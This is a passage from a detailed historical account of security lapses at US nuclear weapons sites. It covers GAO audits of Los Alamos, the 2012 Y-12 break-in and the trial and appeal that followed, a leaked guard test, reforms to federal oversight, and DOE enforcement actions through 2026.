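The laboratory had already made some changes. Soon after the police search, managers said they had secured virtually all the vulnerable USB ports and ordered staff to collect and control all flash drives, though Friedman did not have time to verify this. A DOE official told CBS News he had thought such measures had been taken long ago. By March 2008 Los Alamos had also reduced its vault-type rooms from 142 to 111 and the areas containing Category I nuclear material from nine to one. It was removing the functions on classified computers that let people create new removable media, according to GAO. It told GAO it had destroyed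 an estimated 1.4 million old classified documents.

By December 2008 the laboratory was close to meeting the last deadline. *Lab closing out Security Compliance Order* (2008), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's staff magazine, describes the work as the "equivalent of a tsunami". The team had to win approval for 14 unclassified systems containing more than 20,000 desktop computers and servers, and renew the approval of all the classified systems. The staff evidently worked at a pace that few organisations can keep up for years. A project leader said that many of the people working nights and weekends on this also kept the laboratory's computers running and fought off cyber attacks.

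### Counting the incidents

Congress asked GAO to find out how common such cases were. In January 2008 GAO reported that Los Alamos had recorded 57 incidents, about one a month, that compromised or might have compromised classified information between 1 October 2002 and 30 June 2007.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Most serious class of threat to national security | 37 |
| Confirmed or suspected disclosure of Secret information | 9 |
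| Confirmed or suspected disclosure of Confidential information | 11 |
| Total | 57 |

An incident could be among the 37 in the most serious class even if no outsider had seen anything. That class included Quintana's thumb drive, but also the nine media items from 2003 that DOE believed staff had destroyed before a move. The count could also have missed serious incidents, because the database contained only those that someone had discovered and reported. Quintana's would not have been in it if the police had not gone to her home.

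Laboratory officials said that a fall in the number of incidents between fiscal 2006 and June 2007 showed progress. GAO, which had not tried to analyse trends, replied that the period was too short to establish one. This objection was reasonable, especially as the last year was incomplete. A drop in reports can also mean that employees have become more reluctant to report, a danger that Baker and Hamilton had described after the hard drives went missing.

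### Making the improvements last

In June 2008 GAO reported on whether the laboratory could sustain its progress. It found more than two dozen projects under way to reduce, consolidate or better protect classified material, and later that year described physical security as in a period of "significant improvement". But the laboratory still stored some classified weapon parts in unapproved containers and lacked a reliable way to ensure that staff finished correcting the faults inspectors found. Inspectors had criticised both weaknesses for years.

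GAO had reason to doubt that the progress would last, because an earlier effort had not. The laboratory had corrected a long list of problems during the 2004 shutdown, and managers had paid close attention to security afterward, as they were doing again. Quintana took her documents home 14 months after the laboratory fully resumed work in May 2005.

Laboratory officials told GAO that they would rely on the compliance order, the contractor assurance system and the award fee to maintain the improvements. GAO found problems with all three. The company's actions under the compliance order were due to end in December 2008, and the order had no mechanism to sustain them afterwards. A site office official expected the assurance system to take another three or four years to complete, so it would not be ready when those actions ended.

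The award fee gave the company little reason to look beyond the current year. According to GAO, all but $30,000 of the $1.43 million it could earn for physical security in fiscal 2008 depended on milestones such as issuing plans, publishing policies and maintaining equipment. A senior NNSA security official acknowledged that a laboratory could comply with DOE's requirements without an effective security programme. Milestones do have an advantage, since both sides can agree much more easily on whether the company has published a policy than on whether secrets are safer.

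GAO recommended that the laboratory write a long-term security plan covering all its known weaknesses and that the NNSA tie meaningful payments to carrying it out. The NNSA commented generally on the report but did not respond specifically to either recommendation.

#### Flaws in the networks

In September 2008 GAO reported that 688 foreign nationals had access to the laboratory's unclassified network, about 300 of them from countries that DOE considered sensitive, such as China, India and Russia. The network held sensitive nuclear information and employees' personal details, but no classified files. The laboratory had strong login controls, but a user who had already logged in could create a separate, simple password and use it to reach some of the sensitive material.

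The classified network also had serious problems. GAO's *Information Security* (2009), published ten months after the compliance order's last deadline, lists weaknesses in how the laboratory identified users, controlled their access, encrypted classified information and monitored compliance with the rules. These included the kind of fault that had let Quintana use a printer she did not need. GAO attributed the weaknesses mainly to an incomplete security programme. It also found that the laboratory had left too much to its separate divisions, which applied policy inconsistently.

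The laboratory and the NNSA disagreed about funding for network security. Los Alamos had spent about $433 million on the classified network since fiscal 2001, in 2009 dollars, and annual spending had risen from about $20 million to $80 million. Only $45 million of this went to the core programme for protecting the network, which the laboratory said had received too little to be effective in fiscal 2007 and 2008. The NNSA replied that it had allocated funds according to the resources available and its assessment of the risks. It had earlier complained that the laboratory did not properly justify its funding requests for the unclassified network. GAO also criticised the NNSA because it did not consistently record its funding decisions or work out how a shortfall would affect security.

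GAO made 14 recommendations on the classified network and eventually closed all of them as implemented. It did not verify until fiscal 2014 that the laboratory had a policy for marking the classification level of files on the network and another for keeping an inventory of them.

#### Too few overseers

In October 2007 the site office had 13 security staff, one for each subject it had to evaluate. Officials told GAO this was enough to cover 15 percent of the laboratory's facilities. By April 2008 the number of staff had fallen. The NNSA had recognised that they needed specialist training and certification, but site office officials said the agency had provided no money specifically for this.

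More staff would have helped, but only if they looked carefully and the security ratings reflected what they saw. In 2007 the NNSA's site office at Livermore gave the laboratory's security the highest possible rating. Six months later, DOE's independent inspectors gave the laboratory the lowest possible ratings for its guards' performance and its physical protection of classified material. The inspectors also found that the site office's ratings did not match what its own staff had observed.

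In 2009 GAO recommended that the NNSA review whether the Los Alamos office had enough people to oversee computer security. The NNSA concluded that the office needed more and funded three support staff, all contractors.

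## 2012: the break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 and walked up to the building where the plant stores its highly enriched uranium. Megan Rice was an 82-year-old Catholic nun. Michael Walli, a 63-year-old gardener, and Greg Boertje-Obed, a 57-year-old house painter, were Army veterans. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012) reported that the three knew guards could use deadly force on trespassers. It put the site's stock of bomb-grade uranium at 300 to 400 metric tons.

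At the storage building, the protesters hung banners and crime-scene tape, sang hymns and spray-painted slogans, including "The fruit of justice is peace". They splashed human blood on the walls. POGO's *Y-12 protestors exposed security failures, found guilty* reports that the blood had been frozen and came from Tom Lewis, a dead activist who had wanted to take part in one last protest. The protesters objected to nuclear weapons and to a new uranium processing plant that the government planned to build at Y-12, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Three years after break-in, protesters return to Y-12* (2015).

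When a guard finally arrived, the three offered him bread, read him a message about turning weapons into "real life-giving alternatives", and surrendered. They had done about $8,000 of damage, according to the Sixth Circuit's ruling on their appeal, *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015).

The protesters reached the outer wall of the uranium storage building and hit it with small hammers, but they never got inside or near the uranium. Some accounts blur this, including the Arms Control Association's *Activists Sentenced for Y-12 Break-in*, which says they broke into the storage facility itself. Photographs they later released show the chipped wall and the holes in the fences, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 protesters release photos of blood, slogans on HEUMF* (2012).

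The government was alarmed by how far the intruders had got and how long they had been there. Guards apprehended them after more than two hours, according to *Security Breached at HEU Facility* (Weiss, 2012).

### What happened at the fence

The most detailed public account is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Gregory Friedman, who had also investigated the Quintana case, sent it to the energy secretary a month after the break-in. He left out some details for security reasons and rarely gave exact times, but the order of events is clear.

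The three cut through the outermost fence of the detection zone, a strip of fences and sensors around the store, and set off several alarms. Staff knew about the alarms immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. The fixed camera covering that area could have shown them the cause, but it had been out of service for about six months.

An officer at a post inside the store, next to the point of entry, tried to check with a different camera, which could turn and zoom. The rules allowed this only with the camera locked in position, partly because an intruder can watch a moving camera and stay out of its view. The camera picked up the intruders, two of whom had come through the first fence and were cutting the next one, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the window or gun port beside him.

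Officers then heard hammering on the outside wall and assumed it was maintenance work. They told Friedman that workers often turned up after dark without warning. The NNSA questioned this, so he asked the office that supervises the plant's shifts. Officials there confirmed that roofers and utility crews sometimes worked early in the morning, but said that the guard contractor took part in approving such work. Friedman could not reconcile the two accounts, which left it unclear whether the officers had grown used to unannounced crews at the wall of the uranium store or could have found out that no work was due that night.

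The first officer to reach the scene stayed in his vehicle for a time, talking to a supervisor on a mobile phone. He said he did not notice the three intruders until they walked up and surrendered. He then got out but did not draw his weapon or secure the area. He let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks, and did not guard his weapon against being grabbed. When a supervisor arrived and told him to provide cover while the supervisor put on protective gear, he looked away towards other parts of the site.

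The supervisor secured the three intruders. A lieutenant only then locked down the protected area and sent out tactical teams and armoured vehicles to search for others.

Friedman counted three fences around the store, while the Sixth Circuit judges counted four layers, probably because they included one farther out.

Some of the officers' mistakes are hard to excuse, whatever the state of the equipment. The officer who silenced an alarm at the country's main uranium store should at least have looked out of the window. But Friedman also found that officers were not told about broken equipment when they came on duty, and often discovered it only when they tried to use it. Guard force officials told him they thought a camera that turned and zoomed was acceptable for checking alarms, so the officer who used one was not alone in misreading the rules. Supervisors had also sent the first two responders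 by mobile phone instead of encrypted radio, so other officers could not listen in and investigators had no full recording.

### Broken equipment and the patrols that replaced it

Both the contractor and the local federal staff knew that Y-12 had a large backlog of broken security equipment. The plant classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. Pantex, the NNSA's weapons assembly plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but the NNSA's own policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said that the plant aimed to repair critical items within five to ten days, but later conceded that this was not a requirement.

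Tests missed some of the faults because staff checked only that a device was sending a signal, not that all of its features worked. One device near the store had a feature that had stopped working, and nobody could tell Friedman when it had failed. He thought the feature would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the detection zone, had it been working.

While equipment was broken, the plant relied on compensatory measures. For example, if an alarm went off where the camera was out of order, an officer was supposed to go and look. Such measures are reasonable for a few days, but a federal official told Friedman that some equipment might never be repaired because of cost and the way managers weighed risks.

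Sending officers to check alarms was also a weaker substitute for working cameras than it seemed. An operator with a camera can check an alarm in seconds, but an officer has to drive there and will be less willing to hurry after many false alarms. On 28 July the camera was broken and nobody promptly went to check the alarm.

False alarms made this much more likely. Y-12 had begun using a new security system in early 2012. After the break-in, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked three experts to review DOE's security. One of them, retired Air Force general Donald Alston, said in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013) that the plant had put the system into use despite widely known flaws, and that it produced hundreds of false or nuisance alarms a month. Representative Jim Cooper put the figure at hundreds a day when a House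 Armed Services subcommittee discussed the break-in. Alston's lower figure is probably better because he had studied the site, but even that means several false alarms a day. He argued that the guards had learned from them not to respond with urgency.

Contractor and federal officials received a daily report of all the faulty equipment but, according to Friedman, never worked out the combined effect of the faults. A broken camera is a small problem if the sensors rarely give false alarms and a patrol is nearby, but at Y-12 the sensors were also unreliable and other decisions had reduced the number of patrols.

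### Money, barriers and patrols

The plant still expected to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012, though its security budgets had been falling for several years. Managers had saved money in ways that weakened the defences around the store.

During construction of the store, which finished in 2008, the NNSA dropped plans for an additional barrier to slow intruders, although other parts of the protected area had them. Some officials told Friedman that cost was the reason, but one thought the building's features made the barrier unnecessary. Friedman believed the barrier would have complicated, delayed or perhaps even prevented the intrusion.

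In December 2011 the NNSA told Y-12 to plan for less security funding. NNSA officials said the site was shrinking and new technology would do some of the guards' work. The guard contractor stopped the nightly interior patrols, ran fewer roving patrols and later announced plans to cut 70 jobs. It cancelled the job cuts after the break-in.

The $85 million security improvement programme also took maintenance workers away from repairs, because the same workers had to install the new equipment and maintain the old. Contractor officials told Friedman that staffing had not increased to match, so the repair backlog grew. This left more broken equipment that only patrols could cover, at a time when Y-12 was counting on the new technology to replace patrols.

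Sandra Finan, an Air Force brigadier general who led the NNSA's own review of its security organisation, blamed how managers made these choices more than the size of the budget. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the same people decided what security the sites needed and how much to spend on it, and that they lost sight of those needs as they tried to save money. By default, junior managers accepted risks that the agency's leaders should have considered. She thought the NNSA needed somewhat more security staff and perhaps small budget increases, but not a lot more money.

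Finan also criticised officials' assumption that a site able to defeat a terrorist assault could deal with anything smaller. Because of this assumption, they did not plan separately for lesser events such as a protest. The three people who broke in carried hammers and a loaf of bread, while Y-12 had prepared its guards for a major attack.

### Two contractors, one fence

B&W Y-12, a partnership of Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel National, operated the plant and maintained its security equipment, including the cameras. WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with the NNSA, according to POGO's *'Extensive' Oversight of Nuclear Weapons Facilities Not Such a Bad Idea*. The guards therefore relied on another company to repair the equipment they used.

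The guard company had raised many concerns about the new security system and in some cases recommended delaying it. The guard company and the plant operator set up a working group, which identified several issues it thought the plant had to resolve. But the operator's project manager decided that many of them did not affect the protection of nuclear material and could wait. He could not tell Friedman how many of the issues the plant had dealt with before the break-in.

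This arrangement had caused trouble before. In 2006 Friedman's office found that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers at Y-12 were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company could have given the plant operator the correct measurements before construction but did not.

Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and another of Chu's three experts, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that nobody had been in charge of security, because each contractor could blame the other. The NNSA soon put the guards under the plant operator. Alston and the third expert, Norman Augustine, thought DOE should seriously consider making the guards federal employees instead. Alston admitted that this would separate the guards from the people running the plant, which he disliked as a military man, but he thought a federal force would give all the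 sites common standards. The NNSA's change ended the split at Y-12 but left the guards under a company that was also responsible for production.

### "Eyes on, hands off"

Federal officials at Y-12 knew about the repair backlog, so Friedman asked why they had not made the contractor reduce it. They said they believed that under the contractor assurance system they could no longer intervene to speed up repairs if the contractor had identified the faults and put compensatory measures in place. One official said that he and his colleagues had instructions to evaluate only whether the contractor accomplished the mission, not how it did its work.

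Contractor assurance predated this policy, as the NNSA had written it into the Los Alamos contract in 2005. In 2008 GAO doubted that Los Alamos would have its system ready in time to sustain its improvements. But DOE went further in 2009 and 2010 with reforms meant to let contractors run safety and security "without excessive federal oversight". Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman's reform plan of March 2010 measured success partly by relief from "specific low-value burdensome requirements" and by gains in productivity. That month Chu said he wanted contractors to see the department as a partner and an asset.

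Representatives Joe Barton and Michael Burgess wrote to Chu in 2010 that the reforms would weaken oversight by outsourcing it. Senior Democrats joined them in asking GAO to evaluate the plan.

The approach became known as "eyes on, hands off". About a week before the break-in, Don Cook, who ran the NNSA's weapons programmes, said he had for several years aspired to this kind of oversight of the laboratories and plants.

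Finan told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the oversight system generated a lot of burdensome paperwork, while officials lost the ability to see how well security worked in practice. Poneman said the 2010 plan was supposed to fix this by replacing paperwork with performance tests. He blamed the result on misinterpretation, comparing it to the game of Telephone, in which a message becomes less accurate as people repeat it. Neile Miller, the NNSA's acting head, agreed that senior officials had used phrases that made sense to them but not to staff six or seven layers down.

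In February 2013 another NNSA official, the associate administrator for management and budget, went further and disputed Friedman's finding. He said that "eyes on, hands off" had never applied to security and that some federal officials had misunderstood it.

That may be true of the written policy, but it is a weak defence. In the remarks the committee quoted, Cook did not exclude security from his aspiration for the laboratories and plants. Poneman's plan was explicitly about safety and security. If the officials responsible for watching Y-12's fences thought they were not allowed to order a repair, the effect was the same as if the policy had forbidden it. Poneman told the committee that such an approach "would never work".

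#### How a contractor's opinion became a federal rating

The assurance system also affected what headquarters knew. The contractors assessed their own security, and the site office drew on those assessments to write quarterly reports for the NNSA's security chief. The NNSA used these reports to rate the contractors, so a contractor's favorable assessment of itself could lead to a high federal rating. From at least 2010, the reports indicated that Y-12's physical security was working as intended. Senior officials told Friedman that, before the break-in, they had considered the plant one of the most innovative and best-performing sites in the complex.

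A company has an obvious reason to report good news to whoever decides its pay. Finan found that the federal officials at each site, the NNSA's only oversight staff, were badly placed to correct for this. Many had spent their careers at their site and identified with the work, and she noticed a bias against criticism. Some junior employees knew how serious the problems were, but middle managers blocked their warnings before they reached the top.

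The NNSA pointed out to Friedman that DOE's independent inspectors had visited in May 2012 and concluded that Y-12 had a high probability of detecting intruders. Friedman did not dispute this, but noted that the inspectors had looked only at the alarm system. The alarms did go off on 28 July, but people failed to respond as they were supposed to, and the inspectors had not tested that response.

The same inspection office had identified some of Y-12's deficiencies in January 2009. Poneman said the office should have followed up on them more vigorously and repeatedly. Inspections can accomplish little if nobody returns to check whether the site has corrected the faults, particularly when local federal officials think they cannot demand corrections.

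### The leaked test

After the break-in, DOE sent inspectors to examine Y-12's whole security organisation. They began work on 27 August 2012 and planned to give a sample of guards a written test. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, the night before the test, one of the inspectors found a copy of it, with the answers, while riding in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. According to the Associated Press' *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the copy was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key".

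The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how it got there:

1. The inspection office sent the test by encrypted email to the plant operator and the local federal office, asking them to check its accuracy. The recipients were "trusted agents", people chosen to handle test material in advance.
2. The plant operator forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, who was not a trusted agent. He sent it to two guard officers.
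3. One of the officers mentioned it at a daily meeting as a revised set of "job knowledge questions" and emailed it to the shift captains to help prepare the guards for the inspection.
4. At least two captains passed it on to their subordinates, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards.

Everyone Friedman's staff interviewed at the guard company denied any intention to cheat. Supervisors said they had not noticed the heading. Friedman found this hard to believe, but he had no direct evidence that they were lying. The officer who sent the test to the captains had warned in his email that it "would not be a good idea" to leave the questions lying around or for a guard to have them in hand during an audit. The company's written defence later included a second version of this email, without the words about the audit. The officer said he had considered altering the email, decided against it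 and then printed the wrong version by accident. The company fired him because it thought he had not been fully truthful.

The leak also happened because a contractor was checking the questions for an examination of its own guards. The inspectors explained that they had to send such tests to contractors because federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guard operations to review them. The federal security official at Y-12 had also received the test, but he told Friedman that it was not his role to comment on it. A senior official of the plant operator said that he had handled inspection material similarly at another high-security site. The company later asked the Inspector General's office to clarify that he meant sharing tests with guard managers for checking, not handing them to the guards.

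Friedman thought the leak, like the break-in, showed that federal officials had left the contractor to judge its own work. The NNSA disagreed and blamed a contractor official for abusing his position as a trusted agent. Both explanations fit the facts, because the leak would not have happened if either the operator had kept the test to itself or a federal official had been able to check the questions.

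In 2004 Friedman's office reported that two Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before an exercise, and that it had been told of similar conduct at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 it found that Oak Ridge guards had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. The inspectors rewrote the 2012 test and began sending emails that recipients could not forward.

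### Repairs and dismissals

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in and began repairing them. One repaired camera failed again within days. Poneman told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that by March 2013 all the cameras worked and the average repair took 6.5 hours. In early 2012 a repair could wait six months, but the cameras were evidently not difficult to fix once someone insisted on it.

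The NNSA also suspended nuclear operations at the plant, increased patrols and gave the entire workforce more security training. The plant worked to reduce false alarms and put up more barriers around the store. Officials considered adopting Pantex's practice of requiring the contractor to get federal approval for compensatory measures. Later audits again examined how well Y-12's new equipment worked.

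The NNSA took away its headquarters security policy office's authority to direct the sites, because that arrangement had confused people about who was in charge. Finan recommended that three groups check each site's security: the contractor itself, a team from NNSA headquarters, and DOE's independent inspectors. Poneman accepted the recommendation. The contractor would still assess security first, but the others would no longer rely mainly on its assessment.

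Thomas D'Agostino, the head of the NNSA, announced some of the personnel changes in August 2012, as reported by Huotari (2012), in *Y-12 camera didn’t work, hammering trespassers mistaken for maintenance*. Poneman gave a fuller account in March:

| Who | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| NNSA headquarters | The top three nuclear security officials lost those responsibilities |
| Federal staff at Y-12 | Three officials lost their positions or moved to other jobs |
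| B&W Y-12, the plant operator | Three senior managers lost their positions; the NNSA gave the company 30 days to argue why it should keep its contract |
| WSI-Oak Ridge, the guard company | Three senior managers lost their positions; the company lost its contract on 1 October 2012 |
| Guards | Those who had failed to detect the intruders were suspended |

The government also chose a new company to operate the plant, as part of a plan to put Y-12 and Pantex under one contractor. That plan dated back to a restructuring in 2007, so the break-in cannot have been the original reason for the change.

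Members of Congress thought the wrong people had been punished. Representative Mike Rogers told the House Armed Services subcommittee in February 2013 that only a few guards had been fired, while federal officials had moved to other jobs or retired. He contrasted this with the Air Force, whose top civilian and military leaders lost their posts after its nuclear security failures in 2007 and 2008. In response to similar complaints, Poneman said the department had first removed everyone involved from the protection of nuclear material. He added that dismissing a federal employee required due process, which was still under way in some cases.

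Cooper asked where the taxpayers' refund was for cameras that did not work. He said that, as far as he could tell, the contractors had received excellent ratings and performance bonuses.

### Would the store have held?

Chu called the break-in "an unacceptable and deeply troubling breach". Representative Michael Turner said that if real attackers had come and all the same systems had failed, the result would have been "an absolute catastrophe", according to ClearanceJobs' *Y-12 nuclear security breach raises big concerns* (2012).

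The argument against Turner's view is that the fences were only the outer part of the defence. The uranium was inside a fortified building with armed guards and gun ports, and the activists' hammers only chipped the wall. This is presumably why the official told Friedman that the building's features made the extra barrier unnecessary. Officers would also have been less likely to mistake attackers with explosives for roofers.

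The building may well have withstood an attack, but the break-in is poor evidence of that because the activists did not try to get inside and so did not test the inner defences. Strong walls mainly give guards time to respond, and on 28 July the guards inside the building did not use that time. One missed the intruders on camera, and another silenced an alarm without looking out. Real attackers could have used the same minutes to place explosives against the wall. Without the security details that Friedman withheld, outsiders cannot judge whether the building would have survived.

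### The trial and the appeal

Prosecutors first charged Rice, Walli and Boertje-Obed with trespassing, a misdemeanour, and with damaging government property. When the three refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with one of sabotage, under a Second World War law that carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them of sabotage and property damage in May 2013.

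At trial the three argued that the break-in had done Y-12 a service by leading to better security. The prosecutor answered that the attacks of September 2001 had also led to better security at airports but were still a tragedy. Giving a useful warning is not a legal defence, but Friedman had made a point similar to the activists' when he called the breach a possible "wake-up" call.

In February 2014 the judge sentenced Rice to 35 months in prison and the two men to 62 months each. He also ordered them to pay DOE $52,953, according to *Nun, 2 Others Sentenced For Sabotage*, a local news report.

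The appeal depended on the meaning of sabotage. The law required an intention to "injure, interfere with, or obstruct the national defense". In May 2015 two of the three Sixth Circuit judges decided that "national defense" meant the country's ability to wage war or defend itself against attack. The government had to prove that the activists wanted to impair that ability or knew that their actions were practically certain to do so. As an example, Judge Raymond Kethledge said that slashing a fighter jet's tyres is sabotage at an air base in Alaska but not at an aviation museum.

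The break-in delayed a shipment due that afternoon, and the government then closed Y-12 for 15 days. But the plant held no finished nuclear weapons, and prosecutors did not claim that the closure had affected the size or effectiveness of the arsenal. They also conceded that the activists could not have foreseen such a long closure, because investigating the plant's own failures took up much of that time. Kethledge wrote that responding to intrusions was part of the guards' job.

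Prosecutors also relied on the activists' words, such as Rice's statement that they had come to "begin the work of disarmament". Kethledge considered disarmament their motive, not their intent. They hoped their protest would eventually persuade people to give up nuclear weapons, but their immediate purpose in painting the wall was to protest.

Judge Danny Boggs dissented because he thought his colleagues had invented an exception for sabotage that does little harm. Someone who destroys a load of artillery shells at a factory commits sabotage, he argued, even if the army has plenty of others. Walli had testified that he wanted "all the criminal activities to stop" at Y-12, by which he meant work on nuclear weapons, and Boggs believed a reasonable jury could take him at his word. Boggs had a fair point about the activists' stated aims, but Kethledge's reading better separates a symbolic protest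 from an attempt to disable a weapon.

The court upheld the convictions for damaging property but cancelled the sentences, because the guidelines for that crime alone probably called for much less time than the three had already served. They were free by August 2015, when they returned to Y-12 for a protest rally. Rice, then 85, and Boertje-Obed wore shirts with one of the slogans they had painted on the wall of the uranium store.

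## 2013 to 2026: whether the fixes held

Y-12 had its cameras working again within months of the 2012 break-in, but it made less progress on getting its guards, sensors and access controls to work together. The Inspector General later found that the plant had spent more than $50 million upgrading its physical security, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*. The NNSA had told Y-12 to develop a comprehensive way of managing and integrating its security systems, but the plant had not done so.

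The lack of integration mattered because better sensors alone would not have fixed the problem in 2012, when the sensors worked but the response failed.

The project's managers and a team of consultants both concluded that the new system needed "extensive reengineering". Partly as a result, the estimated cost of completing the upgrades reached $300 million. The NNSA blamed a lack of funding, but the auditors found that it had spent less than 65 percent of the money it had set aside for the work.

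The auditors also found that Y-12 had met all its baseline requirements. They urged the NNSA to write a full plan and carry it out. A later project, the West End Protected Area Reduction, aimed to shrink the high-security part of the plant, which would leave less perimeter to equip and patrol.

Y-12 had started installing a new security system before the break-in, and its guard company had already warned of unresolved problems. At least some of the trouble therefore predated the 2012 reforms, although POGO describes the overhaul as a result of the break-in.

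### The Augustine-Mies report

Congress also asked whether the NNSA itself was part of the problem, and in the defence act for fiscal 2013 it set up a panel to examine how the government ran the weapons complex. The chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin who had already reviewed DOE's security for Chu, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. The panel's report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, came out in late 2014.

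The panel concluded that the NNSA reform, as the government had carried it out, had failed. The agency had never received the independence Congress intended, but it was separate enough to have its own headquarters staff, whose work overlapped with that of DOE's staff. Many officials could therefore give instructions or delay a decision without being responsible for the result. The panel also thought that national leaders had neglected the weapons programme since the Cold War ended, and that mistrust and overly detailed checking had damaged the government's relations with the laboratories.

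Rudman had made much the same complaint about unclear authority in 1999, but he wanted to protect the weapons programme from the rest of DOE. Augustine and Mies wanted to bring it back under the secretary. They proposed replacing the NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside a renamed Department of Energy and Nuclear Security. The secretary would set policy, and the office's director would have clear authority to carry it out. They feared that more independence would deprive the programme of a cabinet member's support. Their position was close to Richardson's when he opposed a separate agency.

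The panel's verdict does not settle which design was better. DOE began by giving its own officials second jobs in the new agency, so the government never properly tried Rudman's plan. Rudman's supporters could blame the department for that, but Augustine and Mies could reply that a secretary accountable for nuclear weapons will always try to control the agency that makes them.

The panel also recommended paying the contractors fixed fees, with longer contracts as the reward for good work, instead of fees that depended on each year's rating. It wanted federal officials to spend less time checking individual transactions. Its complaint was about detailed paperwork, which Finan had criticised too, though after Y-12 the recommendation could sound like another call for "hands off" oversight.

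Congress did not adopt the main proposal, and the NNSA and DOE kept their names and their places in government. In the defence act for fiscal 2016, Congress asked for a plan to improve the NNSA's management, and had the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration follow the work for several years.

The NNSA has since reorganised itself, most recently in 2022. It removed layers of management between its head and the field offices, according to HSToday's *GAO Calls for Updated Policy at the National Nuclear Security Administration*. This fitted both panels' wish for clearer responsibility, and NNSA officials said the changes had made the agency more effective. But GAO found that the agency's policy did not require anyone to assess whether data showed that a proposed reorganisation was the most efficient option. Without such an assessment, it is hard to judge how much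 the changes achieved.

### Notices of violation

DOE's enforcement office investigates serious breaches of the rules on classified information. If it finds violations at a weapons site, the NNSA can issue a preliminary notice, usually with a proposed fine. The contractor can contest the notice, and the case ends with a final notice or a settlement. Violations have three severity levels, and Level I covers those that harmed national security or had a high potential to do so.

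The table lists the main cases since the break-in, drawn from the Department of Energy's *Notices of Violation*, its later announcements and press reports.

| Date of action | Site | Fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Nevada National Security Site | Unauthorised disclosure of classified information | $110,000 proposed |
| July 2015 | Los Alamos | Loss of a classified item | $247,500 |
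| July 2015 | Sandia | Classified weapon design information in a presentation | $577,500 |
| February 2016 | Y-12 | Mishandled classified matter | Notice of violation |
| May 2021 | Sandia | Classified information on unapproved computer systems | Settlement |
| December 2022 | Sandia | Unauthorised electronic equipment in security areas | Preliminary notice |
| October 2026 | Special Technologies Laboratory, Santa Barbara | Classified information on unapproved computer systems | $196,350 proposed |

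These cases show that serious lapses continued, but they are a poor guide to whether lapses became more or less common. DOE does not issue a notice for every incident, so the table cannot be compared with GAO's count of 57 incidents at Los Alamos between 2002 and 2007. The notices also come late. The NNSA first publicly described the 2010 Nevada disclosure four years after it happened, according to Jacobson's *NNSA Proposes $110,000 Fine for Security Incident at Nevada National Security Site* (2014). Lapses from the past few years may therefore be missing from the table.

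#### An item that never left

The 2015 Los Alamos case involved a secret weapons item that the laboratory had supposedly shipped to Nevada in 2007. The NNSA concluded that the laboratory had never sent it, the Associated Press (2015) reported. For years the laboratory wrongly assumed that the item had been safely destroyed, according to Truthout's *Nuclear Weapons Labs Hit With Sizable Fines for New Security Violations*. The laboratory's own inquiry could not rule out that someone had compromised classified information.

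The NNSA thought the inquiry was poor as well. Security at the item's location had dropped from the level of a Material Access Area, the most strictly guarded kind, to that of a Limited Area. According to the final notice, quoted by ExchangeMonitor, the company did not recognise this and so never considered that someone could more easily have removed the item undetected. The company challenged the preliminary notice, but the final one still listed two Level I violations and one Level II. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015) for Los Alamos also cites the company's self-assessments, the same kind of check that federal officials had relied on too heavily at Y-12.

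In 2004 the laboratory had searched for two disks that existed only in its inventory records. This time a real item was wrongly recorded as being in another state, which is a more dangerous mistake because nobody looks for an item that appears to have left.

#### Knowing what is secret

Sandia's 2015 fine was over 13 slides in an employee's presentation that contained classified information. Some of it was Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, a label for especially sensitive facts about how a weapon works. The violations began in 1997 but were discovered only in 2012, according to Bradley and Tabirian (2015), in *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information*. One of the six violations was failing to carry out required classification reviews, in which a trained person checks whether material is classified. Such a review could have caught the slides before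 anyone showed them.

In June 2021 someone complained anonymously that a Los Alamos employee had been posing as a derivative classifier for more than a year. Derivative classifiers decide whether unmarked documents are classified, and the laboratory trains them and appoints them in writing. Investigators confirmed that the employee had reviewed and marked documents without that authority, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022).

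The inspectors blamed unofficial lists of classifiers, weak annual security training and a shortage of staff in the classification office. They also found that the laboratory checked too narrow a range of past decisions. The laboratory's managers accepted the findings and made corrections. Before the corrections, a colleague who trusted one of the employee's markings could have unknowingly sent a secret document over an open network.

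Vaults and bar codes protect only what someone has already recognised as secret, so they do not prevent this kind of lapse. The blocked ports that Los Alamos introduced after the Quintana case have the same limit. They stop people from copying files off a classified computer, but an employee can still type a classified fact into an unclassified one, perhaps without realising it is classified.

#### Unapproved machines

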